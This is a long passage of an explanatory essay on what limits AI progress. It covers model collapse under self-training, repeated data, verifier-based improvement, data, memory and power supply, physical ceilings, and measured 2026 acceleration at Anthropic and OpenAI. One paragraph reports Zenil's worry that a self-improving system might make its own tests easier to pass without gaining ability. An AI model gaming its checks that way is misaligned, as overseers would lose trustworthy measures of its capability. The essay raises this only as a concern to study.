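1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²

times the first error, which never exceeds 1.65. The nth batch makes up only 1/n of the data, and its effect on the squared error is 1/n². After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times the original with replacement and about 1.6 times with accumulation. If the model discards the old data but writes an ever larger set, the error is about five times the original and keeps growing slowly.

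The result for images was weaker. A model that generated faces still got slowly worse when the data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared from its pictures. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) mentions other researchers who argue that accumulating data only delays collapse, or that collapse persists even in a mixture of real and AI data. The dispute is partly about definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues speak of collapse only if the error keeps growing, so a model that levels off at a permanently higher error has avoided collapse by their definition, though others might still call that collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes a proof that stable training requires a high enough share of real data.

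AI text can even help if it stays close to human text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on ordinary web pages, AI-rewritten web pages and AI-written textbooks. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rewritten and two thirds ordinary pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Rewritten pages alone gave no such speed-up, and textbooks alone did notably worse. One likely reason is that rewriting keeps most of what the human author wrote, while a textbook generated from a few keywords contains mainly what the AI had already learned. The study covered only one round of training, so it can't show what happens if each model writes the next one's data.

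### Reading the same text again

A fire destroys its wood, but training leaves the text intact, so a model can train on it again. However, the amount the model can still learn from the text runs out. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how quickly repetition loses its value. According to the summary in *q0* (2026), training on the same text up to about four times is nearly as good as training on an equal amount of fresh text, and the benefit declines after that.

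*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) gives their formula for the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as E passes through the same text:

D = U × (1 − (1 − δ)^E) / δ

U is the amount of distinct text, and δ is the share of its value that the text loses with each pass. If δ were 5 per cent, four passes would be worth 3.7 times the original text, 20 passes 12.8 times, and 100 passes 19.9 times. With more passes, the total would approach 20 times the original but never reach it.

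In practice, a model trained with too many passes over the same text starts to memorise it, predicting that text better and new text worse. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that when this happens depends on the training method. A model of 1.5 billion parameters, trained on a billion tokens of text with batches of the usual size, did best after 8 passes. Smaller batches, which make each adjustment noisier, raised this to 20. Further changes, such as joining the documents in new combinations on every pass, raised it to 32. For a model a tenth of the size, the number of useful passes rose from 40 to 240.

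The benefit was smaller than it appears from these numbers, since the larger model's perplexity fell by only about 16 per cent in total. Small batches also require many more sequential steps, which extra chips can't speed up much. Min estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of unique text would need more than 20 years to get nearly all the benefit, so time would replace data as the limit.

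Other methods reduce the need for data more directly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combined several separately trained models and estimated that, with unlimited computing power, the group could match a baseline trained on 5.17 times as much text. A single model an eighth of the group's size could learn from the group and keep 83 per cent of the benefit of combining the models.

### What an outside check adds

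A program that learns chess or Go by playing against itself produces all its own games, but the rules determine who wins. A proof checker rejects an invalid proof however confident the model is, and a computer can run and time code that a model writes. In each case, the model can make many attempts, keep the successful ones and learn from them.

This procedure does not limit the model to the level of its human examples. If the model can prove a theorem once in 100 attempts, 500 attempts will almost certainly include a valid proof, even if no person has ever found one. Training on that proof can make the next model succeed more often, so it can try harder theorems. By contrast, a model trained only to imitate human text cannot get any better at that task once it reproduces the text perfectly.

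*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and ranks their checks by strength, from formal proof checkers down to a model's opinion of its own work. Researchers had demonstrated stronger improvement where the checks were stronger. In one of the studies it describes, AI agents received written instructions for their tasks. Instructions written by people raised the success rate by 16.2 percentage points, while those written by AI brought no measurable gain.

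A filter helps only with what it tests. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) had four models write programs and train on them for five rounds. Some runs kept every program, some kept those that passed a fixed rule, and others kept those that the model itself rated highest. The fixed rules tested either whether Python could compile a program or whether the program was long enough and not too repetitive. The table shows the share of problems each model solved on a standard coding test, with the best result for each type of filter.

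| Model | Start | No filter | Fixed rule | Model's own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2 | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model got worse under every filter. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training requires an outside check, and they prove that filtering by a model's own ratings has no effect once the model approves everything it writes. But their results only partly support this conclusion, because filtering by the model's own ratings worked better than the fixed rules in three of the four cases. On a second coding test, two of the models did best with no filter.

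The fixed rules were probably too weak for a fair test, since a program can compile and still give the wrong answer. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the compile check raised the share of selected programs that ran to 90 per cent, from 33 per cent, but the model still lost about three quarters of its score. Checking whether the programs solved the problems would have been closer to the rules of chess.

### Where the gains stop

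Zenil compared closed and open loops in a small experiment with 48 hidden rules, each generating a string of zeros and ones. A program saw the first eight digits, looked for a rule that fitted them, and received one more digit in each of 14 rounds. In the closed loop, that digit was the program's own prediction. In the two open loops, it was a true digit from the string, taken either from a random position or from the position where the best candidate rules disagreed most.

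The closed loop finished by correctly predicting 53.8 per cent of further digits, about the same as at the start and hardly better than tossing a coin. The loop with random true digits reached 99 per cent, gaining about 3 percentage points a round on average, and usually found the exact rule. The loop that chose its digits reached 100 per cent and found the rule in about five rounds on average, compared with seven for random digits. In all three loops, the program's rule fitted every digit it had accepted, so that fit could not be used to tell whether the rule was right.

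The open loops stopped improving because they had solved the puzzle, and only a new one could have brought further gains. The experiment is also very simple, since the hidden rules came from a list of 11,250 and the program used a method suited to finding them.

Language models can stop improving before they have solved every problem. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), Chen and colleagues trained models on competitive programming problems with an automatic grader. The models' scores rose and then collapsed within the same run, in some cases to nearly zero. Standard methods for keeping a model close to its earlier version did not prevent the collapse, so an accurate grader is not always enough to keep a model improving. The researchers tested one family of models and one fairly simple training algorithm, and they do not claim that other methods would fail in the same way.

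A model also learns less from a grader that only marks answers right or wrong as the model improves. If ten attempts at a problem all succeed, there is nothing to correct, and if all ten fail, there is no success to learn from. The useful problems are the ones the model sometimes solves. Once it has mastered these, it needs new ones just within reach, like the robot in the apple-picking model. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) compares training beyond this point to a model copying itself. Its method for getting past the plateau is to select and add outside examples.

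### Zenil's limit on self-training

Zenil also gives a general argument that a model cannot improve by imitating itself. Suppose a new model trains only to match the output of the old one, with unlimited samples and perfect training. Its expected loss is

loss = H(Q) + D(Q, R)

Q is the old model's distribution of outputs and R is the new model's. H(Q) measures how varied the old model's output is, which the new model can't change. D(Q, R) measures how far the new model differs from the old and is zero when they are identical, so the best possible successor is an exact copy. With a limited number of samples, the copy is imperfect and loses variety, as in the dice example.

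An earlier version of the paper went further and claimed that collapse was inevitable if the share of outside data fell towards zero. The current version shows why this is wrong. Suppose the outside data are accurate and make up 1/2 of the training mix in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. The original error falls to a tenth after nine rounds and keeps shrinking towards zero. If the shares are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. The results differ because the first series of shares adds up to infinity, while the second has a finite sum. Outside data can therefore keep correcting the error even as their share shrinks towards zero, provided that the share doesn't fall too fast.

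The argument doesn't settle how much more a model could learn from the data it already has. Calculation can't create new information about the outside world, but it can reveal what existing information implies. For example, the factors of a large number are fixed, but finding them can take enormous effort. Chen and colleagues describe a model that got better at mathematics, science and coding from questions alone, with no answers, tools or teacher, by training on those of its own solutions that it accepted. This doesn't contradict the argument, because selecting answers is more than imitation, but nobody knows how much a model can improve this way.

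The paper's full title says that human-level AI, superintelligence and the singularity are not near without "symbolic model synthesis", by which Zenil means building explicit, testable models such as programs or equations. This claim doesn't follow from the argument about imitation. Zenil counts systems that run code, consult a proof checker or perform experiments as open, and says that an ordinary language model that learned to build and test explicit models would meet his requirement.

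His more serious worry is that a system might make its own tests easier to pass without becoming more capable. The rules of chess never change, but a system that improves across all of science would also have to improve its tests. Using a second model as the judge may not solve the problem, since models can share the same errors.

### From small models to leading ones

A model that trains only on its own output resembles bacteria in a sealed flask, and an outside check resembles the fresh liquid dripping into an open one. But bacteria use up their sugar, while training doesn't use up a model's original text, which is why keeping that text helped so much. Fresh liquid also only keeps a culture at a steady size, while a supply of checked answers can improve a model in every round until the useful problems run out.

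The models in the collapse experiments had between 9 million and 7 billion parameters, and it is hard to know how the results would change with size. A larger model may copy its predecessor more faithfully and judge answers better, but its mistakes may also be harder to detect. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) mentions evidence of collapse in models beyond toy size, but *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis which found that severe collapse depends on strong assumptions and that collapse may be milder in realistic training. AI companies can filter their data, mix in human text and test answers, protections that many of the experiments deliberately left out.

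Shumailov and Gerstgrasser both measured how well a model predicted the original text. This test can detect decline but could miss improvement beyond the original, because a model that learned to write better stories than those in its training set could score worse. Coding problems and mathematical proofs are better for detecting such improvement, but they cover only part of what AI research involves.

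The strongest loops may be the hardest to study. Chen and colleagues point out that outsiders can learn about self-improvement inside the leading AI companies only from what those companies publish.

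## Data, chips, power and public response as limits on AI growth

The models in those experiments were small enough to train on modest amounts of text and few chips. The largest models need so much text, memory and electricity that they affect the supply. Training doesn't use up the text, but AI companies compete with other buyers for memory chips and electricity. Their spending also pays for new factories and power plants, which take years to build and then increase the supply.

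### How much human text there is

In its 2024 paper *Will we run out of data?*, Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated the stock of public human-written text worth training on at about 300 trillion tokens, or some 240 trillion English words. The 90 per cent range is 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, and the estimate already allows for training on the same text several times. Epoch AI gave an 80 per cent chance that developers would use up this stock between 2026 and 2032.

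The date when companies run out of training text depends partly on how large they make their models. With a given amount of computing, a company can train a large model on less text or a smaller model on more. Training is most efficient at about 20 tokens per parameter, and at that ratio the text would last until about 2028. But small models are cheaper to run, so a company with many users may prefer to train a smaller model on more text. At five times the efficient ratio, the text would last until 2027, and at a hundred times, only until 2025. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 at about ten times the efficient ratio. Leading companies rarely disclose how much text they use, so outsiders can't tell which have already run out.

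Epoch AI's *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026. It counted about 10 trillion tokens, roughly half from sources such as books and scientific papers. Epoch AI revised the forecast after researchers later found that carefully filtered web pages could be even more useful, which raised the estimate fivefold, and that models could benefit from training on the same text several times, which raised it by another factor of two to five.

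Hubbert's oil forecast went wrong in a similar way. Counting a stock can help predict what will be scarce if methods stay the same, but not which substitutes people will find.

AI could keep improving after the text ran out, because developers could enlarge their models without adding text. Epoch AI estimated that this would be worth up to a hundredfold increase in training computing, or nearly seven doublings, before the gains levelled off.

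### More from the same text

When Epoch AI made these estimates, AI-written text had reliably improved models only in narrow fields such as mathematics and coding. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues have since used it to get much more training value from a small collection of ordinary web text (*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, 2026).

Researchers trained a model of 3 billion parameters on 5 billion tokens of educational web pages. After brief training on examples from a stronger model, it rewrote the pages as tutorials, tables, mathematical explanations, and questions and answers. The researchers then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of pages and rewrites. Without rewrites, training for more than about three passes over the pages made the model worse at predicting new text. The best mixture did better than the pages alone at every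 level of computing. It contained 13 per cent rewrites when the researchers used as much computing as three passes over the pages, and 71 per cent when they used as much as 24 passes.

The model that rewrote the pages had been trained almost entirely on those same pages, so little of the gain can have come from outside knowledge. The result doesn't contradict the experiments in which models collapsed, because every rewrite started from a human page and the experiment ran for only one generation. Nobody knows how many times in a row the process would work.

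In a second experiment, a 22-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture containing 32 per cent rewritten text. The model that rewrote the text was much smaller, but its training had used ten times as much computing as the new model's. The new model predicted text better than the rewriter on 10 of 16 collections, though slightly worse on average, so the rewriter's ability did not set a firm limit on the new model's.

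If the model that rewrites the text is the same size as the model being trained, a rewritten token takes about two thirds more computing than an original one, because the rewriting model has to read the page and write the new version. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, also used extra computing to get more from limited text. Their models learned to predict the next token both from normal text and from a copy with random tokens hidden, which makes memorising less useful. This helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text, but every training step needed a second pass through the model. The largest collection they used had 400 million tokens, so the factor could be different for a leading model.

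Training a model on problems whose answers can be checked automatically needs even less human text, but it needs chips to produce and grade the attempts. All these methods use more computing to make up for a shortage of text. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), a paper on another such method, describes computing as no longer the main bottleneck, which is hard to believe given the high price of memory in 2026.

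### Memory and processors

An AI chip needs nearby memory to hold the model it is running. High-bandwidth memory, the fastest kind, contains the same DRAM that phones and laptops use as working memory, so phone makers and AI companies depend on the same factories.

*New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) cites an estimate by the market research firm IDC that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of available DRAM and NAND capacity. Some of those agreements may be with buyers outside AI, so AI's share could be lower than half.

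DRAM and high-bandwidth memory nearly doubled in price in the first quarter of 2026, according to *AI is gobbling up the world's memory chips* (Yang and Chang, 2026). Mediasat's *IDC* (2026) reports that average DRAM prices rose another 47 per cent and NAND prices 63 per cent in the second quarter. In August, IDC (2026) put memory costs at more than four times their level a year earlier.

Phone makers are losing this competition. They shipped 1.27 billion phones in 2025, and IDC expects 1.09 billion in 2026 and 953 million in 2027. It expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. In February, IDC still expected total shipments to grow by 1.9 per cent in 2027, but by December it expected them to fall by 12.6 per cent. Another firm, Counterpoint, expects a fall of only 6 per cent, according to Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200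 phones by 105 million* (2026).

AI can't grow much further just by taking memory from phones. If it already used half of all memory, one more doubling would leave none for anyone else. After that, growth would need new factories or models that need less memory. New capacity is due in 2028, but IDC expects manufacturers to offer it first to AI and server customers, who pay more. ChannelNews' *Smartphone Prices Could Jump 30% In 2027 As AI Fuels Memory Shortage* reports that some large cloud companies have secured supplies through to 2030 and 2031.

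The shortage also gives manufacturers the money to expand. IDC expects their revenue to grow four- to fivefold in 2026. As with shale oil, scarcity makes it worthwhile to produce more, but here increasing production takes years. Manufacturers may also hesitate, because a factory ordered during a boom could open after the boom ends.

A chip shortage has already interrupted the growth of training runs once. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, but a run using 100 times as much computing as GPT-4's would have needed about 800,000 for months. Developers had also found cheaper ways to improve models, so they had less reason to train a much larger one.

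The interruption was short. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive training run now costs about ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023. Another chart by Poleg, with data up to August 2026, shows the computing power used for training still growing exponentially. Both charts use Epoch AI's estimates, which are uncertain for recent models. Both also track the largest run so far, which can never fall, so a slowdown would appear only as a flat stretch and could take a while to recognise.

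### Power and building times

Electricity is supplied at a limited rate, like the tryptophan that dripped into Novick and Szilard's vessel of bacteria. Using power today need not reduce tomorrow's supply, but the rate of supply limits how many chips can run at once.

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimated that data centres use 1 to 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. They attributed 10 to 20 per cent of that to AI, or 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of all electricity. They guessed that AI's share of all electricity could rise a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30 per cent. That is 6.6 doublings, some of which have presumably happened since early 2025.

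A company can run short of power long before the world does, because it needs a large supply at a particular place by a particular date. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long a single AI lab has to wait at different levels of spending.

| Spending on computing | What the lab has to wait for | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
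| $30 million to $1 billion | Purchased chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new cutting-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

The longer chips take to arrive, the more of them a lab has to plan for before anyone knows whether AI will earn enough to pay for them. If a lab wants to triple its chips every year, it has to plan for three times its present stock when chips take a year to arrive, and 81 times when they take four years. The generation time of the software loop should fall as AI takes over the work, but that of the physical loop gets longer as spending rises, unless AI and robots learn to build much faster than people do.

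### If training computing grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how slower growth in computing would affect AI progress. They measured progress by METR's time horizon, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's research computing grew at nearly the same rate over that period.

Their model is Jones's equation with one change. The research effort consists only of the computing spent on experiments, so more researchers contribute nothing without more chips. Under steady growth, the model reduces to

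growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of computing

where c is a constant estimated from past data. If computing grows half as fast, so does the time horizon, and its doubling time goes from seven months to 14.

In OpenAI's spending forecasts from 2025, computing grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. With that slowdown, the model predicts a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay grows from four years to seven if AI has to complete month-long tasks 80 per cent of the time instead of half the time. Harder milestones come later, so more of the growth needed to reach them falls in the slow period. The dates are probably too late, because they assume that the time horizon doubles every seven months, while Tadepalli's figure for the years since 2023 is 131 days.

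Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families whose members differ in size but share training methods. Each tenfold increase in training compute lengthened the time horizon about 2.8-fold. This held fairly well across a 10,000-fold range of compute, with some levelling off at the top. If the levelling off is real, a slowdown delays a one-week time horizon by seven years instead of two.

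However, a test with fixed methods can't show where better methods come from. The model assumes that they come from experiments and would arrive more slowly if experiments slowed down. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion. When they added human researchers to the model, halving the growth of computing cut the growth of the time horizon by 45 per cent instead of 50. But this calculation assumes that staff grow 1.6-fold a year, and AI researchers could multiply much faster than that.

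*METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that in 2024 and 2025 companies gained about two years of extra progress through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Their spending on computing grew no faster than before. Another equally effective method could make up for slower growth in computing, at least for a while.

### How AI changes its own surroundings

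Companies have published a great deal of AI-written text on the web since 2023, so a new collection of web pages is a less reliable sample of human writing than an old one. Roberts and colleagues therefore kept only pages archived before 2023, which excludes most AI text but also everything people have written since. If all developers did the same, their stock of human text would have stopped growing in 2022. It is unclear how much training on a mixture of human and AI text harms leading models.

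Question-and-answer sites may decline for a related reason. A programmer who asks a chatbot doesn't post the question in public, so nobody posts an answer that later models could learn from. The chatbot's owner sees the conversation, so some knowledge that would have been public may become private. Any estimate of how much this slows or helps AI progress is a guess.

AI companies also drive up the price of memory for themselves when they compete for it, so each dollar buys fewer chips. So far this seems to have hurt phone makers more. Many people can keep an old phone for another year, while AI companies have kept buying memory at the higher price.

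Better models also help AI grow by earning more money, which pays for more chips. This is the loop of Newman's factory owner, and it could stop in the same way if a dollar spent on chips no longer earned back a dollar, even with plenty of silicon and sunlight left.

AI can also help design better chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that each doubling of all the inputs to chip research produced roughly five doublings of computing per dollar. Such high returns would make this a powerful loop, but the estimate comes from human research and includes laboratories and equipment as well as thinking. AI would supply only the thinking, so Forethought expects lower returns from it. The loop is also slow. Training a new model takes about three months, while manufacturers need many months to start producing a new chip design and make enough chips to matter.

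### Public response

People can also decide to slow AI down, which makes acceleration less likely than Forethought's odds suggest.

Governments would have more opportunities to intervene in some loops than in others. A single company could run the software loop on chips it already owned, most likely in the United States. Faster progress in chip technology would also involve suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Building chips on a vast scale would require mines, factories and power plants in many countries, and Forethought expects companies to favour places with strong industry and permissive rules. Opposition in one country might therefore move construction elsewhere without stopping it.

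Public opposition may grow along with AI. More capable systems can do more damage when they fail, and a larger industry affects more people through phone prices and building sites. This correcting feedback would be slow, because legislatures tend to act after an accident and laws take time to come into force. As in the equations with a delay, a response quick enough for a technology that doubles every few years could come too late for one that doubles every few months. Nobody has reliably measured the strength of this feedback.

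The effect of a public response also depends on whether it pauses training or limits the supply of chips. Suppose a company stops training for two weeks while its chip deliveries continue. If its stock of chips triples every year, it will restart with about 4 per cent more than it had. After a year's pause, it would have three times as many, and progress might then be unusually fast. A pause leaves the chips in place, just as a rainy week leaves the fuel in a dry forest. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, a rule that halved the growth of computing would halve the growth of the time horizon for as long as it was in force.

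### How much room physics leaves

Davidson and colleagues also estimated how far AI could grow without human obstacles. They measure growth in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. A tenfold gain, or about 3.3 doublings, can come from ten times as many chips or from software that needs a tenth as many.

For software, they compare AI with the brain, which they estimate performs about 10^24 operations over a human lifetime of learning. They assume that training GPT-6 would take 10^29 operations, each about as useful as one in the brain. Software would then need to improve 100,000-fold, or five tenfold gains, to match human learning. They add another 4 to 12 tenfold gains because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution probably didn't find the best way to learn. This gives a range of 9 to 17 tenfold gains, with a midpoint of 13.

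Physics limits how energy-efficient chips can become. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, which allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. At roughly ten erasures per operation, a chip could perform 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, three million times as many as chips could in early 2025. For chips of the present kind, the estimated limit is only a 200-fold improvement.

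The estimate for chip production multiplies a hundredfold rise in AI's share of electricity by a 3,000-fold rise in energy from solar power on Earth. Collecting all the sun's energy from space would allow a further billionfold increase.

| Source of growth | Tenfold gains | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 13 (range 9 to 17) | 43 (30 to 56) |
| Chip technology, present kind | 2 | 7 |
| Chip technology, up to Landauer's limit | 6 | 20 |
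| Chip production, with energy on Earth | 5 | 17 |
| Chip production, added by solar power in space | 9 | 30 |

If software efficiency triples every year, 13 tenfold gains would take about 27 years. The low and high estimates of the total gain differ by a factor of 100 million and would take 19 and 36 years. If AI made software progress ten times faster, all three times would fall to between two and four years. But capabilities grow much more slowly than effective compute. Forethought estimates that, if past trends continue, the full software gain would equal about four jumps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

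The software estimate is the weakest. It depends on a rough comparison with the brain, and its central value is the middle of a very wide range. Forethought's paper a month later gives 13 tenfold gains in its summary and 12 in its main text, a small difference compared with the uncertainty. The total also depends on the assumption that software and chip gains multiply each other, but many past software improvements mainly helped larger models.

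The production estimate counts only energy, not memory, materials or land. The Earth receives somewhat under 10,000 times as much energy from sunlight as people use. A 3,000-fold increase in energy use would therefore mean collecting roughly a third of that sunlight, and people would almost certainly object long before collection reached that scale.

The chip estimate has the firmest basis, but even for chips a substitute is conceivable. Landauer's limit applies only to operations that erase information, and a computer built from reversible steps could in principle avoid most of them.

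## Measured AI progress in 2026 and the search for signs of slowing

Physics seems to allow dozens more doublings, but AI progress could slow long before reaching that limit if chips or useful ideas run short. Measuring progress is the direct way to find out whether it is slowing. If AI is on a logistic curve, the slowdown should be visible by the time it is halfway to its ceiling.

The main measurements in 2026 indicated that AI progress was speeding up. Anthropic and OpenAI shared some of their internal records, and most of these show faster progress than in 2024 and 2025. The size of the speed-up varies by company and measure, and researchers disagree about how much of it is due to AI.

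### Anthropic's doubled pace

METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, conducting about 15 interviews and examining data on unreleased models, headcount and training compute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

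The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic had earlier reported a speed-up of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, so people who tested only public models would have seen less acceleration.

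METR is confident that Anthropic did not achieve this acceleration by expanding the computing power it uses for training faster than before. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check that guess. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the removed details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR adds that much of the removed evidence was ambiguous enough that its own staff disagreed about what it meant.

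In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, a much higher figure. METR considers this very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

OpenAI asked its research staff what they would give up to keep their AI agents for three months, a question that is harder to answer carelessly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a median answer of 40 per cent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing. If a team's output were proportional to its headcount, giving up 40 per cent would break even when agents raised everyone's output by about two thirds. This rough conversion gives a speedup much closer to METR's twofold estimate than to a twelvefold one.

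### A lasting acceleration or a single step

OpenAI's own figures show a much milder jump than Anthropic's, although a similar one would be expected if AI were speeding up all AI research. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, reports that leading models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the capabilities index, compared with 14 points a year in Epoch AI's estimate since late 2024.

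One possible reason is that OpenAI had its jump earlier. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. These models work through a problem in writing before answering, and OpenAI trained them with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain that jump. The speed of Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025, so the company may have got the same benefit later. METR similarly warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

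The gains may also be concentrated in the skills that developers train for. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures of AI capability around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, based on a coding test called WeirdML V2, kept rising in a straight line. That test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on.

Spending is another possible cause of the acceleration. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. This can be true even if METR is right about training compute, because companies also spend money on staff, experiments and running their agents.

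If Anthropic's progress sped up only once, its scores should keep rising at the new rate in 2027, whereas the rate itself should keep increasing if better models are speeding up the work on their successors. A year of scores since the change is too little to tell which explanation is right.

### Predicting the next token

Both companies have also published their models' pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and a lower loss means better predictions.

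OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the loss of the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which is equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, or 2.5 tokens. A model with a loss of about 0.76, or 2.1 tokens, began to solve open problems in mathematics one after another.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data, leaving out one internal model. Pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI expects further major abilities to appear at a loss of around 0.69. Falling from 0.76 to that level would take more than three years at the old rate and between five and six months at the new one.

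OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes more specifically that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining and, when it solved the problem, could apply two years of accumulated human research at once. The fast fall in loss would then partly make up for the slow fall before it. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by an average of about 0.06 a year, nearly three times the old rate but well under half the new one.

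Some of the bend could also come from the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz mentions that Ord is concerned about this and that the code sample is small, but doubts that the measurement explains the curve.

The loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers had found another way to improve their models, through reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and doesn't affect the loss. Someone who watched only the loss could therefore have wrongly concluded in 2025 that AI had saturated. The Chinese site IT之家 lists Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

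| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text best but scored well below o3, which had practised reasoning.

Loss also has a floor above zero, because nobody can predict every token of a text. OpenAI doesn't know where that floor is. If it is 0.6, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about half of the avoidable loss, and if it is 0.3, about a quarter. The curve must flatten near the floor, but OpenAI expects smaller reductions in loss there to bring larger gains in ability. A flattening curve would therefore be poor evidence that models had stopped improving.

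### The limit moves to the slowest step

OpenAI also estimates how often agents complete research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Some of the increase may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate.

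The averages hide large differences between kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

Suppose a project needs 100 hours of monitoring and 100 hours of writing serving code. Suppose also that agents instantly complete a share of each task equal to their success rate on it, and that their failures create no extra work. People would still have to do 21 hours of monitoring and 75 hours of coding, so the project would go about twice as fast. Serving code would grow from half the work to 78 per cent of what remained. If agents could do all the monitoring, the project would go only 2.7 times as fast as it would without them. If they became as good at writing serving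 code as they are at monitoring, it would go 4.8 times as fast.

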